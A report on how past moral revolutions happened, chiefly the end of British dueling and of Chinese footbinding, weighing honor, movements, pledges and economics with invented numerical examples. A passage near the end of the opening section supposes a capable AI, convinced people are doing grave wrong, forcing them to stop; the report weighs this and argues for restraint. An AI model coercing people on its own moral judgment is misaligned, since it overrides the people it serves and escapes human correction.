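# How past moral revolutions happened, and which of their methods an AI could use without force

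## What is a moral revolution, and why is argument alone said not to explain one?

A moral revolution is a large change, over a historically short period, in both what a society does and what its members think is right. The usual examples are the end of dueling in Britain, the end of footbinding (breaking and tightly wrapping young girls' feet to keep them small) in China, and the abolition of slavery in the British colonies. Each practice lasted for centuries and then collapsed within a few decades. Yet people had known the arguments against each one for generations before it collapsed.

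*The Honour Code*, a 2010 book by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, compares the ends of duelling, footbinding and slavery in the British colonies. People had objected to all three practices long before they ended. When the Duke of Wellington, then the British prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea in 1829, he violated English common law, canon law and Christian moral teaching, as the historian David Brion Davis recounts in The New York Review of Books. None of those prohibitions was recent. Louis XIII of France had outlawed duelling in 1626, yet by one estimate French officers fought another 10,000 duels between 1685 and 1716. Enlightenment philosophers also thought the practice irrational, according to The Independent's review of Appiah's book. In China, the scholar Che Ruoshui asked in the 13th century what use there was in inflicting such pain on small girls who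 had done nothing wrong. Manchu rulers issued edicts against footbinding in 1636, 1638 and 1664, but gave up in 1668 after few Han Chinese families had obeyed. A handful of Quakers protested against slavery from the late 17th century, well over a hundred years before Parliament voted in 1833 to end it in the colonies.

Appiah concluded that new reasoning could not have ended these practices. In a passage from *The Honor Code* reproduced on the book's Barnes & Noble page, he denied that "people were bowled over by new moral arguments" and he explained the change through honor instead. Other philosophers reject that explanation but agree with him about argument. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (2022), by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, surveyed two decades of writing on the subject. It found that writers disagreed about the speed, the causes and even the definition of a moral revolution,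 but agreed that rational argument alone never produces one.

An argument that circulated for three centuries without effect cannot by itself explain why a practice collapsed in one particular decade. Something else must help explain the timing, but the argument may still have been indispensable to the collapse.

Davis also doubts that the premise holds for slavery. He points out that people around the world accepted slavery for millennia with hardly any protest. Aristotle, Augustine and Aquinas thought it a necessary part of an imperfect world, and John Locke defended it in the Americas. The Quakers as a body remained deeply involved in slaveholding and slave trading until 1758–1761. Large numbers of British, French and American people encountered antislavery arguments only in the late 18th century, and the first antislavery societies date from 1775 onward. On this account, the argument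 reached a mass public at about the time organized opposition began, roughly as one would expect if argument mattered a good deal.

The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, interviewed in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, takes a position between the two views. He says almost every ethical or religious system has called slavery "against nature", and people in slaveholding societies could see that it was wrong, but they found reasons to accept a particular system or the enslavement of a particular group. So opposition to slavery became a public cause long after people first thought slavery was wrong.

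The puzzle is therefore strongest for dueling, which church, state and philosophers had all long condemned in public, and somewhat weaker for footbinding. The reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor in 1898 that mothers with bound feet bore weak children and that the custom made China an object of ridicule. Davis considers his points about weak offspring and national competition new and important, but they were more about national strength than about what binding did to girls. The claim that "everyone already knew" is hardest to defend for slavery.

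### What counts as a moral revolution

Philosophers took the idea of a moral revolution from the study of science. Thomas Kuhn had described scientific revolutions as switches between paradigms, or whole frameworks of concepts and standards. In 1974 K. P. Parsons applied this description to morality, with the "women's revolution" of the 19th-century United States as her main example. Four years later, Palmer and Schagrin objected that moral life has nothing like Kuhn's sequence, in which an anomaly builds into a crisis and a new paradigm replaces the old one. That dispute is still open. Most writers keep the analogy for the bafflement that follows a revolution, when people look back at their own recent customs and ask, in Appiah's phrase, "What were we thinking?"

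Definitions of a moral revolution differ in ways that affect what we can learn from history. Dan Lowe counts a moral revolution when a substantial majority of a society accepts a general moral belief that a substantial majority had previously rejected. By that definition, a revolution against footbinding could be complete while parents still bound feet. Robert Baker's definition requires dissidents who set out to alter their community's sense of morality, and he calls change without them "drift". Klenk and colleagues compare this requirement to the intention to kill in the definition of murder. If we used only Baker's definition, we could never discover that a change in prices or class structure had produced a moral revolution nobody intended, because we would have to call the result drift. Defining a moral revolution by its size, speed and effect on behavior leaves its cause open to investigation.

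Scholars disagree about how quickly moral revolutions happen. Appiah describes "a large change in a small time", while Baker notes that generations may pass between a revolutionary idea and a change in how the community behaves. Klenk and colleagues suggest that both may be right, since the preparation can be slow and the change in behavior sudden.

This is one reason to keep opinion, law and behavior apart. They can change decades apart, and in any order. The law against dueling came first, by some two centuries, and gentlemen ignored it. Opinion changed first on British slavery. In the 1770s British and American politicians were already blaming each other for it, which Brown takes as a sign that both sides recognized a problem. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and colonial slavery in 1833, and even then the law required most of the roughly 800,000 people it freed to work for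 another four years as unpaid "apprentices". The Chinese republic banned footbinding in 1912, but in parts of the countryside most families continued it into the 1920s, so the date of the ban is a poor guide to when girls' feet stopped being bound. Petitions and pamphlets are also limited evidence, since they show only the opinions of the people who signed or wrote them.

In this report, "progress" means only the end of practices that nearly everyone now condemns. Slavery is illegal in every country, although it persists illegally, and Brown observes that nobody today argues for restoring it. Studying how it ended requires neither a theory of moral truth nor the assumption that moral revolutions are improvements. Nigel Pleasants holds that the concept implies progress, but Baker counts the medical ethics of Nazi Germany as a moral revolution for the worse. A method that helped to end footbinding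 might work equally well for a bad cause. Klenk and colleagues suspect selection bias in the literature, since most of its examples are changes that the scholars writing about them approve of.

### Why a convincing argument can leave a practice standing

The simplest reason is that people often fail to act on what they believe. Brown made this failure a main theme of *Moral Capital*, his book on the origins of British abolitionism. Many people in the 18th century reacted to news of the slave trade with horror and then went about their day. He thinks such inaction is normal and that mobilization is what needs explaining. He compares it to eating meat, which in his view we know is cruel and unnecessary, but "it's just what we do."

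Green (2010), *What will future generations condemn us for?*, quotes at length a newspaper essay in which Appiah gives three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. People have already heard the arguments against it; its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering a moral reply; and those who benefit avoid learning the details, as buyers of sugar avoided thinking about how slaves grew it. A planter or merchant who appealed to necessity could grant that slavery was wrong and still ask how anyone would grow cotton without it. Pleasants argues that the lack of a worked-out alternative can hold back a moral revolution, and further proof that the practice is wrong would not supply one.

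Argument faces a different obstacle when a practice is a convention, which each person follows because nearly everyone else does and would drop if enough others did. Colleagues in an office may buy one another presents every December. Most would gladly stop, but anyone who stops alone looks stingy, so the buying continues. Footbinding was a convention to some degree. Custom required Chinese parents to keep their sons from marrying women with unbound feet, so even a mother who was fully persuaded that binding was wrong had reason to fear that her daughter wouldn't find a husband without it. Gentlemen were under similar pressure to duel. Wellington fought a duel against his own inclinations because he would have lost his standing by refusing. Argument persuades people one at a time, and the first people persuaded would be penalized for abandoning the custom while most others still followed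 it.

Pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it, is easy to confuse with convention. Suppose a lecturer asks whether anyone is lost. Every student is, but nobody raises a hand, because each takes the others' silence for understanding. They don't know that others are lost too, and they would learn it if one student raised a hand. The office colleagues may already know that they all dislike the presents, but someone still has to be the first to stop giving them.

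Pluralistic ignorance is also much harder to demonstrate for the past, since there were no private polls of what 18th-century gentlemen thought about the duel. People can also keep quiet because they profit from a practice, without misjudging what their neighbors think. Brown describes "a certain kind of conspiracy of silence" around slavery in the British Empire, and he explains it by saying that slavery benefited everyone except the enslaved.

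### Four levers and a rival explanation

If argument was not enough, something else must explain the timing. The historical and psychological literature describes four main candidates, called levers here because they are means of changing a practice. Honor and status work when people who continue a practice begin to lose the respect of those whose respect they want. Social movements organize people who already object, so that they act together in public. Contact between groups, where it works, does so by letting people meet those they had despised or ignored. Laws and institutions can forbid a practice, withdraw official support from it, or show people what others now approve.

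In practice, honor and organized movements overlap as causes of moral change. Appiah told Big Think in 2010 that honor is an entitlement to respect under some code, and that it matters for moral revolutions because it mobilizes people who care whether they live up to a standard. His chapter *Making Change* ties the success of movements to the identities they create, such as "abolitionist", and these identities involve self-respect as well as membership in a movement. A historian who finds honor and organization rising together in the 1820s will have trouble telling which caused the change.

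The main rival to all four is economic change. On this view, a practice ends when it stops being profitable, or when new kinds of work and wealth remove the reasons for it, and campaigners take credit for a change that would have happened anyway. The best-known version is Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), which argued that Britain abolished slavery once its Caribbean colonies had gone into economic decline. According to Davis, research from the 1970s onward undermined this by showing that the British slave system was still expanding at the start of the 19th century. He adds that this left historians without an explanation, because they were still unwilling to believe that hard-headed politicians had acted from pure benevolence. The economic explanation is more viable for footbinding. Some anthropologists hold that cheap machine-made cloth removed a reason for keeping daughters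 at sedentary handwork.

Philosophers have been slow to study the economic and material causes of moral revolutions. Klenk and colleagues find three models of how these revolutions happen: Appiah's, which centers on honor; Baker's, which centers on dissidents; and one that emphasizes economic and material conditions. The third is mainly a suggestion to borrow from research on political and industrial revolutions. Hopster, Arora and colleagues similarly complain in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* that scholars have not rigorously investigated technology's role in moral revolutions. One exception is Baker's argument that the stethoscope and the microscope helped to turn American opinion against abortion in the 19th century.

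### Force, social pressure and manipulation

The methods also differ in how much choice they leave to the people whose conduct is to change. Suppose a man keeps parking in a bay reserved for disabled drivers. A warden who tows the car or fines him uses force, which here means physical compulsion or the threat of it, and includes legal penalties. Neighbors who stop greeting him apply social pressure, because he remains free to park there but loses their goodwill. A neighbor who invents a disabled child next door to make him feel guilty is manipulating him. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing their judgment, so it can work without a lie, as when a company hides the "cancel" button behind six screens and relies on its customers' fatigue. Someone who truthfully explains to him who needs the bay and why is not using force, social pressure or manipulation.

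"Without force" is a weaker condition than it sounds, because it allows campaigns of lies and social pressure, which can be brutal, as it was for gentlemen who declined duels. Laws nearly always have some force behind them. British abolitionists won over much of the public and then Parliament by largely peaceful means, but the resulting statute bound slaveholders whether or not they agreed. After 1815, Brown says, Britain used diplomatic and military pressure to make Portugal, France and the Netherlands give up their slave trades. He doubts that those countries would have acted without it.

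These distinctions bear on artificial intelligence because a capable AI system might become convinced that humans are doing something gravely wrong, and might have the means to make them stop. The conviction need not be eccentric, since Appiah lists industrial meat production and the prison system among the practices that later generations may condemn. A system that looked only at how long people ignored sound objections to slavery or footbinding could conclude that persuasion is hopeless and that more people are harmed every year it waits. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what ended those practices. If honor, movements, contact or institutions did much to end them without compulsion, a system that refuses to coerce people still has something effective to offer. If the decisive factor was usually force, or a change in prices that no campaigner controlled, then restraint would let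 more harm continue, and the case for it has to rest more heavily on the chance that the system is mistaken. People can ignore a mistaken argument much more easily than they could escape compulsion by a powerful system that had made the same mistake.

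## How did dueling end in Britain, and why did it last longer elsewhere?

A duel was an arranged fight between two gentlemen over an insult, with matched weapons and agreed rules. The insulted man first wrote to demand an explanation or an apology. Each man named a second, a friend whose first task was to settle the quarrel in writing. If that failed, the insulted man sent a formal challenge, and the seconds agreed on the place, the distance and the signal to fire. After the two men exchanged shots, the seconds decided whether to end the duel. Neither man was required to aim at the other.

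Earlier duels were much bloodier. When the Duke of Buckingham fought Lord Shrewsbury in the reign of Charles II, two companions on each side joined in, and two of the six men died. Shoemaker (2002), *The taming of the duel*, studied surviving accounts of duels in the London area and found that more than a fifth of the men who fought with swords died and another quarter were wounded. The first London duel with pistols took place in 1711, and by the early 1760s pistols were more common than swords, according to The Victorian Web. Shoemaker found that pistols cut the risk of death to about a third, or roughly one man in fifteen. Both death rates are probably too high, because a duel that hurt nobody was less likely to leave a record.

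Pistols also suited men who had never learned to fence. One challenger, John Knill, told his opponent that neither of them knew enough about swords, and suggested weapons "which may be carried in the pocket". By the end of the 18th century, seconds mediated instead of fighting, and men dueled more to show courage than to defeat their opponents.

### Wellington and Winchilsea, 1829

The duel between Wellington and Winchilsea is unusually well documented because Wellington's second kept the papers. *Gentlemanly Satisfaction* (Dolphin, 1996) reconstructs the duel from them. Wellington's government had decided to let Catholics sit in Parliament. On 16 March Winchilsea, a fiercely Protestant peer, published a letter in the *Standard*, a London newspaper. He accused Wellington of helping to found King's College London, an Anglican institution, as a cover for "the introduction of Popery into every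 department of the State". Winchilsea had made similar attacks in the House of Lords, but the parliamentary privilege that protected him there did not cover a newspaper letter.

Wellington asked whether the letter was genuine and, when Winchilsea confirmed that it was, asked for "reparation". Winchilsea offered to express regret if Wellington would first state that he had not been planning the Catholic measure when he supported the college. Wellington refused to justify himself to a man who had insulted him. Their seconds, Sir Henry Hardinge for Wellington and Lord Falmouth for Winchilsea, negotiated through Thursday night and most of Friday. They had already agreed on the time and place when Wellington wrote his formal challenge, demanding the satisfaction "which a Gentleman never refuses to give".

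The parties met at Battersea Fields, south of the Thames, soon after eight on Saturday morning. Falmouth wanted the men 18 paces apart, but Hardinge insisted on 12. Falmouth was shaking so badly that he had trouble loading a pistol. At the word "fire" Wellington raised his arm, hesitated when he saw that Winchilsea had not moved, then fired and missed. Winchilsea fired into the air. Falmouth at once produced a written statement of regret. Wellington objected that it was not an apology. Falmouth penciled in the words "in apology", and Wellington rode away.

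Winchilsea had decided on all this the night before. In a sealed letter to Falmouth, he admitted that he had been wrong to publish and promised not to fire at Wellington and to express regret after the first shot. He wrote that he could not do so earlier without risking "imputations which would have made Life to me utterly worthless". An apology before the duel would have looked like fear, but it became honorable once he had stood still while Wellington fired at him. Falmouth thought the letter to the *Standard* indefensible but still served as his second. Winchilsea's first choice, the Duke of Newcastle, was out of town and wrote in his diary that he was relieved to have escaped such a distasteful duty.

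Wellington's motives were more mixed. The courts were closed until May, and he expected the Catholic bill to pass or fail by the middle of April. He later told the Duke of Buckingham that when he read Winchilsea's letter, "I immediately perceived the advantage it gave me." By his own account, the duel put a stop to the slanders against him. His aides had the correspondence published in a government newspaper the same day. He was therefore less trapped by honor than he first appears, but the duel could help him only because other peers still respected a man who fought.

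In 1829 the dueling code was under attack but still in force, and public reaction to Wellington's duel was divided. George IV approved. Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher and reformer, scolded the duke for risking the whole machinery of government. Dolphin finds that outside Winchilsea's faction about as many people praised Wellington for the challenge as blamed him, and that those who blamed him did so for endangering his life. Some critics attacked dueling itself. *Wellington's reputation enhanced*, from King's College London, quotes the *Morning Herald*, which asked how the multitude could respect laws that the great openly defied, and the diarist Charles Greville, who called the affair "very juvenile". William Heath's cartoon *The Field of Battersea* shows the duke as a lobster, slang for a red-coated soldier, in a monk's robes and rosary. Those details mock his Catholic policy at least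 as much as dueling.

### Why refusing cost so much

The code was strongest in the army. *Killing with Courtesy* (Banks, 2008) describes a Captain Bulkley who, in 1785, responded to another officer's offensive behavior by asking for a court of inquiry, which was the lawful remedy. His fellow officers refused to speak to him until he had fought.

Economists have tried to explain why a group would enforce such a dangerous custom. Allen and Reed's *The Duel of Honor* (2006) treats the duel as a screening test for social capital, meaning a man's investment in his standing and connections, which nobody could observe directly. Patrons filled high offices at the time, and they wanted men who would lose too much standing by betraying them. The duel identified such men because only a man with a large investment would risk his life to protect it.

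Some invented figures illustrate the idea. Suppose one gentleman values his place in society at £10,000 and another, less well established than he looks, values his at £1,000. Both value their lives at £60,000. If a duel carries a one-in-fifteen chance of death, each man's expected loss from fighting is £4,000. The first man fights and the second declines, so patrons can tell them apart. If the chance of death is one in a hundred, the expected loss is only £600, both men fight, and patrons learn nothing. If the chance is one in five, the expected loss is £12,000 and both decline. With these figures, a duel distinguishes the two men only when the chance of death is between one in sixty and one in six.

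The model explains several oddities of dueling. Men fought over trifles because the cause of the quarrel hardly mattered to the test. Gentlemen would not duel with social inferiors because no patron was considering those men for office. A weapon that took little practice suited the test because patrons were not looking for fighting skill.

Its account of how dueling ended is weaker. If dueling ended when patronage did, it should have continued in Britain after 1850, because Britain introduced open competition for most civil service posts only in 1870. Prussia had been examining candidates for its higher civil service since the 18th century, yet its officers kept dueling until the First World War.

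### Appiah's theory of honor

Appiah starts from the same pressure to fight but explains it by what gentlemen cared about. He defines honor as an entitlement to respect, and an honor code as the rules by which a group decides who has that entitlement. The people who recognize the code, and whose respect counts under it, make up an honor world. Someone with a sense of honor cares about deserving respect, which is different from receiving it. In an interview with Big Think, Appiah gives the example of the swindler Bernie Madoff, who gained seats on charity boards and respect he was not entitled to by giving away money he did not have.

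An honor code need not be moral under this definition, and some codes require murder, as in honor killing. A gentleman of 1800 could therefore believe that dueling was a sin and a crime and still feel bound to fight, because his honor world consisted of other gentlemen, and they despised men who refused.

Appiah argues that the honor code turned against the duel when the honor world changed. Newspapers, working-class literacy and democratic politics exposed gentlemen to the judgment of people outside their class. At the same time, merchants, lawyers and doctors took up dueling, so it no longer marked a man as a gentleman. Oscar Wilde said that war would fascinate people as long as they thought it wicked, and would stop when they thought it vulgar. Appiah applies this to dueling, writing that it was "the increasing vulgarity of the duel that finally made its wickedness perspicuous" (quoted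 by Davis in The New York Review of Books). People then began to ridicule duels. A man fought to keep the respect of others, so he had no reason to fight if they would laugh at him for it, and eventually honor required a gentleman not to issue a challenge.

Appiah does not claim that morality was irrelevant to the end of dueling. People had always had moral reasons to condemn the duel, but once a man also lost respect by dueling, his conscience no longer conflicted with his concern for his standing.

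### The last duels

Dueling was always rare. Corfield, in *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling*, reports Shoemaker's count of 236 duels in the London area between 1660 and 1830. Duels were most frequent from 1776 to 1800, averaging 4.5 a year, so nearly half of the known duels took place in those 25 years. Better records for the later decades probably explain part of this peak.

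The final decline seems to have been slow at first and then abrupt. In Kent, shootings fell from 17 percent of killings in the 1830s to 2 percent in the 1840s, according to figures that Banks cites. Many of those shootings were not duels, and Kent had large garrisons, so the figures are only a rough guide to the timing.

In 1843 Lieutenant Munro killed his brother-in-law, Lieutenant-Colonel Fawcett, in a duel in London. The following year the government amended the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code, to discourage dueling and to declare it honorable to offer and accept an apology, which gave a challenged officer a respectable excuse to refuse. Historians generally count a duel near Portsmouth in 1845 as the last fatal one between Englishmen. Davis writes that one English gentleman killed another as late as 1852, but most accounts identify the two men who fought that year as French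 political exiles. Wellington himself eventually joined an anti-dueling society (Harvey 2011, *Analysing honour*). Dueling disappeared in Britain little more than two decades after a duel had strengthened him as prime minister.

### Ridicule, class, law and the army

Many historians credit the middle classes with ending dueling in Britain. Donna Andrew argues that a new commercial class rejected the aristocratic idea of a gentleman and condemned dueling as an upper-class vice. James Landale (2010) writes that businessmen objected to dueling because they could not risk their lives in every commercial dispute and because they put their firms and families first.

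Andrew and Appiah both give the middle classes a leading part in ending the duel, but Andrew argues that merchants despised and avoided it, while Appiah argues that they took it up and so lowered its prestige. The known duels fit Andrew's account better. Banks found firm evidence of only seven duels involving lawyers between 1800 and 1840. The nearest duel he found in the Manchester newspapers he searched was between two militia officers in Liverpool in 1805. An index to a Hull newspaper lists none from 1794 to 1825. Corfield says that by the early 19th century dueling was largely confined to young men of the elite with military backgrounds. The stories about humbler duelists look like jokes. *The Times* reported in 1786 that two tailors had met in Hyde Park over a woman, and it printed the identical story in 1791.

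Appiah's theory could be right even if no tailors fought duels, since jokes about tailors with pistols might have embarrassed gentlemen anyway. But newspapers were printing such jokes in the 1780s, when dueling was near its peak, and gentlemen kept dueling for another half-century. Appiah discounts moral argument because people had heard it for so long without acting on it. By the same test, ridicule was not enough either, unless something made gentlemen more sensitive to it after about 1830. Andrew's account is also incomplete, because it explains why merchants did not duel but not why peers and officers stopped.

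Shoemaker argues that dueling became less violent in the 18th century because of a growing dislike of violence, a more inward idea of honor, and new standards of polite and sentimental conduct for men. Men could also defend their names in the newspapers or the courts. He rejects both the middle-class explanation and the idea that official suppression tamed the duel. The changes he describes fit the falling death rate well but the end of dueling less well, because London duels were most frequent in the last quarter of the century, when polite standards had already had much of their effect. The lower risk of death may even have helped the custom survive.

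Fear of the law is also a doubtful cause. Killing a man in a duel was murder, but courts had long been lenient with duelists who followed the rules. In 1822 James Stuart killed Sir Alexander Boswell, son of Samuel Johnson's biographer, while Boswell was trying to fire in the air, and an Edinburgh court acquitted him. The House of Lords acquitted Lord Cardigan in 1841 after he had wounded an opponent. If prosecution ended dueling, convictions should have become more common before duels became rarer. These acquittals suggest otherwise, though a full count of trials would be better evidence than a few famous cases.

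The army is a stronger candidate. Its officers made up a large share of the remaining duelists, and it had once punished men like Bulkley for refusing to fight. When it reversed that policy in 1844, it removed much of the pressure on officers to duel. But the army may have been following a change in opinion. It would help to compare officers with civilians before and after 1844, and the regular army with the East India Company's separate forces. Company officers were still dueling in 1842, when a Lieutenant Nation insulted an opponent who declined a second shot, as Secrist recounts in *Coffee and Pistols for Two*.

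The best evidence would be what happened to men who refused challenges. If opinion among gentlemen turned first, a man who refused in the late 1830s should have kept his friends, his club and his commission. If the army's rule ended dueling, refusing should have harmed an officer as much in 1843 as it had harmed Bulkley in 1785. Club minutes, private letters and regimental records could show which explanation is closer to the truth. A collection of newspaper reports can't settle the question, because newspapers had little reason to report a refusal that did a man no harm.

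### France, Germany and the American South

Dueling lasted into the 20th century in France, Germany and Italy. These countries also had newspapers, growing middle classes and laws against killing, so none of these can have been enough to end it.

France is the hardest case for Appiah. According to *On Their Honor*, a Washington Examiner review of a book on dueling in literature, middle-class Frenchmen after the Revolution claimed the duel as a privilege that now belonged to them, rather than rejecting it as an aristocratic abuse. Dueling therefore spread down the social scale, as Appiah says it did in Britain, but in France this made it last longer. Politicians and journalists of the Third Republic dueled to show that they were as honorable as any nobleman.

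In Germany, the army and the universities kept dueling going. Middle-class men learned the code in student fraternities and later as reserve officers, and an officer who declined a challenge could lose his commission. Following the code proved that these men had risen into a higher social class, so they did not want to abolish it.

The American South fits Appiah's theory better, although Davis complains that he never mentions it. Planters, politicians and newspaper editors dueled up to the Civil War and sometimes after it, in defiance of state laws. Appiah observes that white people's honor in a slave society depended on the complete dishonor of the enslaved. A white elite whose standing rested on that hierarchy had little reason to care what Northern critics or the people it enslaved thought, so its honor world stayed closed to them and its dueling code survived.

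These cases suggest that when an honor world opens to new people, what happens to its customs depends partly on what those people want. In Britain many of them brought evangelical religion and commercial habits that made the duel look foolish, while in France and Germany many wanted to share a distinction their fathers could not have had. This explanation is a conjecture, but it accounts for the different outcomes better than vulgarity does.

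Lower risk may have helped the continental duel to last. Banks cites an Italian count of 3,918 duels between 1879 and 1899, in which only 20 men died, and Mark Twain mocked French duels for their lack of danger. Such low risk is hard to reconcile with Allen and Reed's explanation. Patrons should have learned very little about who had standing to lose from a test that nearly everyone survived, yet men kept dueling for decades.

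### Does honor explain the change or only describe it?

Davis criticizes the claim that dueling ended because it became dishonorable, which may sound like saying only that people turned against it. He says Appiah doesn't explain where the new kind of honor came from or whether it lasted. Davis thinks it more likely that the old moral and legal arguments gained force once social class and public opinion had changed. The Independent's reviewer, David Goldblatt, also believes that shifts in class power drive the revolutions Appiah describes. Harvey, a Marxist, goes further and argues that a rising capitalist class replaced the aristocracy, whose customs disappeared with it.

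The best reply is that a change in class power still has to affect what a particular man does when he receives a challenge. Winchilsea was religious, dueling was illegal, and he already accepted that he was in the wrong. He still went to Battersea Fields because of what other gentlemen would say if he apologized too early. A wider franchise or a richer merchant class could keep such a man at home only by changing what he expected other gentlemen to say, and honor is a good name for this link between class power and his decision. The importance of other gentlemen's opinions also helps explain why dueling ended quickly. Each man who refused a challenge without losing his friends made refusal safer for the next, so a small shift in opinion could grow.

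The reply keeps honor as part of the mechanism but gives up the larger claim that honor explains the timing of the change. Long before the change, some Enlightenment critics argued that declining a challenge took more courage than accepting one. In 1829 other critics said that Wellington should have treated Winchilsea's insult with contempt. Both groups offered gentlemen an honorable way to avoid a duel, and the earlier one had little effect for generations. A reformer can propose a new standard of honor, but it protects nobody until the people whose respect matters adopt it, and Appiah's theory explains much less about how to get them to do so.

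## How did footbinding end, and was it the campaign or the economy?

Chinese parents who wanted to leave their daughters' feet unbound faced much the same problem as a gentleman who wanted to refuse a duel. If they acted alone, other families might reject their daughters as brides. Some reformers therefore got families to promise one another that they would all stop together. Scholars still disagree about whether those promises ended footbinding, because the custom disappeared at about the same time as factory yarn and cloth were destroying the market for what many footbound girls made at home.

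### The practice and the campaign against it

A mother usually began binding her daughter's feet when the girl was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole toward the heel and wrapped the foot in a tight bandage that stayed on day and night. The aim was a bowed foot about four inches long. Mackie writes in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that the first six to ten years were extremely painful, and he repeats an estimate that one girl in ten died. Those deaths would have been hard to count, but the lasting damage is well documented. *Consequences of foot binding among older women in Beijing, China* (1997) found that, among women over 70, those with bound feet fell more often and had more trouble squatting or getting up from a chair.

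Footbinding probably began among court dancers in the 10th century and spread down the social scale. By 1835, according to Mackie, between 50 and 80 percent of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place. The exceptions were mainly poor families who needed women to work in the fields or workshops, and groups such as the Hakka, a branch of the Han Chinese.

The Manchu emperors, who ruled China as the Qing dynasty until 1912, issued early edicts against footbinding that achieved nothing. Sources disagree about the dates. Mackie puts the main attempt in 1665, Rose Hadshar's *How moral progress happens* (2022) describes a proposal of 1664 that the court withdrew, and Cartwright's *Foot-Binding* (2017) lists bans in 1645 and 1662. In 1838 the emperor condemned the practice again but did not try to enforce his view.

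Organized opposition started with foreigners. In 1874 a member of the London Missionary Society founded the first anti-footbinding society for Chinese converts. Its members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The society borrowed the idea of a pledge from American temperance campaigners, who asked people to sign a promise not to drink. Chinese reformers founded their own societies in 1883 and 1895, but local opposition destroyed both. Also in 1895, ten women of different nationalities, led by the wife of a British merchant, started the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai to reach the non-Christian elite. Chinese reformers tried again in 1897 with an Anti-Footbinding Society that eventually had 300,000 members. By 1908 a committee of Chinese women was running the Natural Foot Society.

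Government bans followed, but unevenly. The emperor banned footbinding in 1898, but the court soon repealed the ban. Hadshar dates the ban that replaced it to 1902, although other scholars date it to 1905. Hadshar dates the republic's ban to 1911, but the republic did not begin until 1 January 1912, and Mackie dates the ban to that year.

Chinese reformers made footbinding a question of national honor. Kang Youwei's complaint that the custom made China ridiculous helped persuade the emperor to ban it in 1898. Kang and his ally Liang Qichao also argued that footbinding weakened the country by making half its people unproductive. China's humiliation by foreign armies, both shortly before the ban and after the Boxer Rebellion, an antiforeign uprising that began in 1899, helps to explain the timing. Chinese critics had called footbinding cruel for centuries, but educated men had not cared what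 Europeans thought of Chinese women's feet until foreigners entered what Appiah calls their honor world.

National honor explains why reformers and officials opposed footbinding better than it explains why village mothers stopped binding their daughters' feet, since those mothers weren't trying to impress foreigners. The appeal to national honor also harmed women whose feet were already bound. Liang described them as parasites, beasts and slaves, and his description became the standard one. These women were now blamed for the nation's shame, though their mothers had bound their feet when they were young children.

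When footbinding stopped, it stopped quickly. The best-known figures come from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area about 125 miles south of Beijing. Mackie writes that its population went from 99 percent bound in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. That cannot be right of the whole population, because women with deformed feet in 1899 did not all recover or die within 20 years. Mackie's figures come from Sidney Gamble, who published a study of the area in 1943. According to Cartwright's summary, a 1929 survey of more than 500 families there found that almost all women over 40 had bound feet, as did about half of all females.

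The percentages make sense if they group women by when they were born. Big Think's *How to Change Society* presents them this way, reporting that 99 percent of women born before 1890 had bound feet and none born after 1919 did. The 94 percent would then refer to women born in the 1890s. So nearly every Tinghsien girl who reached the usual age for binding around 1900 had her feet bound, and no girl who reached it after the mid-1920s did.

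### How a pledge can end a custom

Mackie wanted to explain how footbinding could survive for a thousand years and then end within a generation. He treats it as a convention in the marriage market. Mackie draws curves without figures, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose the families in one district marry among themselves, and let x be the share of other families who choose natural feet. A family that binds its daughter's feet gets a benefit of 2x, which rises with x because bound feet are a bigger advantage when fewer of her rivals have them. A family that chooses natural feet gets 10x − 4, which rises faster because each additional family that accepts natural feet is another one the girl's parents can approach for a husband.

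When everyone else binds, a family gets 0 from binding and −4 from natural feet, so it binds. Every family would prefer that all choose natural feet, which would give each of them 6, but no family can bring that about alone. The tipping point comes when half of families choose natural feet, because 2x equals 10x − 4 at x = 0.5. If more than half do, each family does better by stopping, and the custom collapses. With fewer, families still do better by binding, and the district slides back to universal binding.

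Getting half the district to switch at once would be hard, but a smaller group can also benefit from switching together. If 40 percent of families choose natural feet, each gets 10 × 0.4 − 4 = 0, the same as when everyone bound. Any larger group gains. Its members also have a reason to recruit their neighbors, because each new family widens the choice of husbands and wives.

The reformers also tried to change what families thought of the two choices. They explained that the rest of the world did not bind girls' feet, and they described the harm of binding and the advantages of natural feet. Suppose these arguments lower the value of binding to 2x − 1 and raise the value of natural feet to 10x − 2. The table shows the value of each choice before and after persuasion.

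| Share of others with natural feet | Binding, before | Natural feet, before | Binding, after | Natural feet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −4 | −1 | −2 |
| 12.5% | 0.25 | −2.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 100% | 2 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

After persuasion, binding is still the better choice if no other family has stopped, with a payoff of −1 against −2 for natural feet. Pamphlets alone would therefore leave every mother in the district unhappier about binding and still doing it. But persuasion has lowered the tipping point from 50 percent of families to 12.5 percent. If 40 percent have already pledged, the others now get −0.2 from binding and 2 from natural feet, so they stop too. Without persuasion, the same pledge would have failed in this example, because 40 percent is below the original tipping point.

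The promise not to let sons marry women with bound feet made the pledge safe to sign. If 40 families promised only to leave their daughters' feet natural, each could still look for a daughter-in-law with bound feet, and the 40 girls might find that even the other member families did not want them. The promise about sons gave the girls at least 40 households to marry into.

Mackie goes too far when he writes that any temptation to break the pledge disappears once the group is large enough to benefit. In the example, a family that broke its promise when 40 percent had pledged would get 0.8 instead of 0. Until the district reaches the tipping point, something else has to keep people to their word. That may have been honor. Mackie notes that the first societies had members pledge publicly within their churches, and that breaking a public promise damaged a family's honor. The appeal to honor failed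 to protect men who refused duels, but it could work here because the members had created a small honor world of their own.

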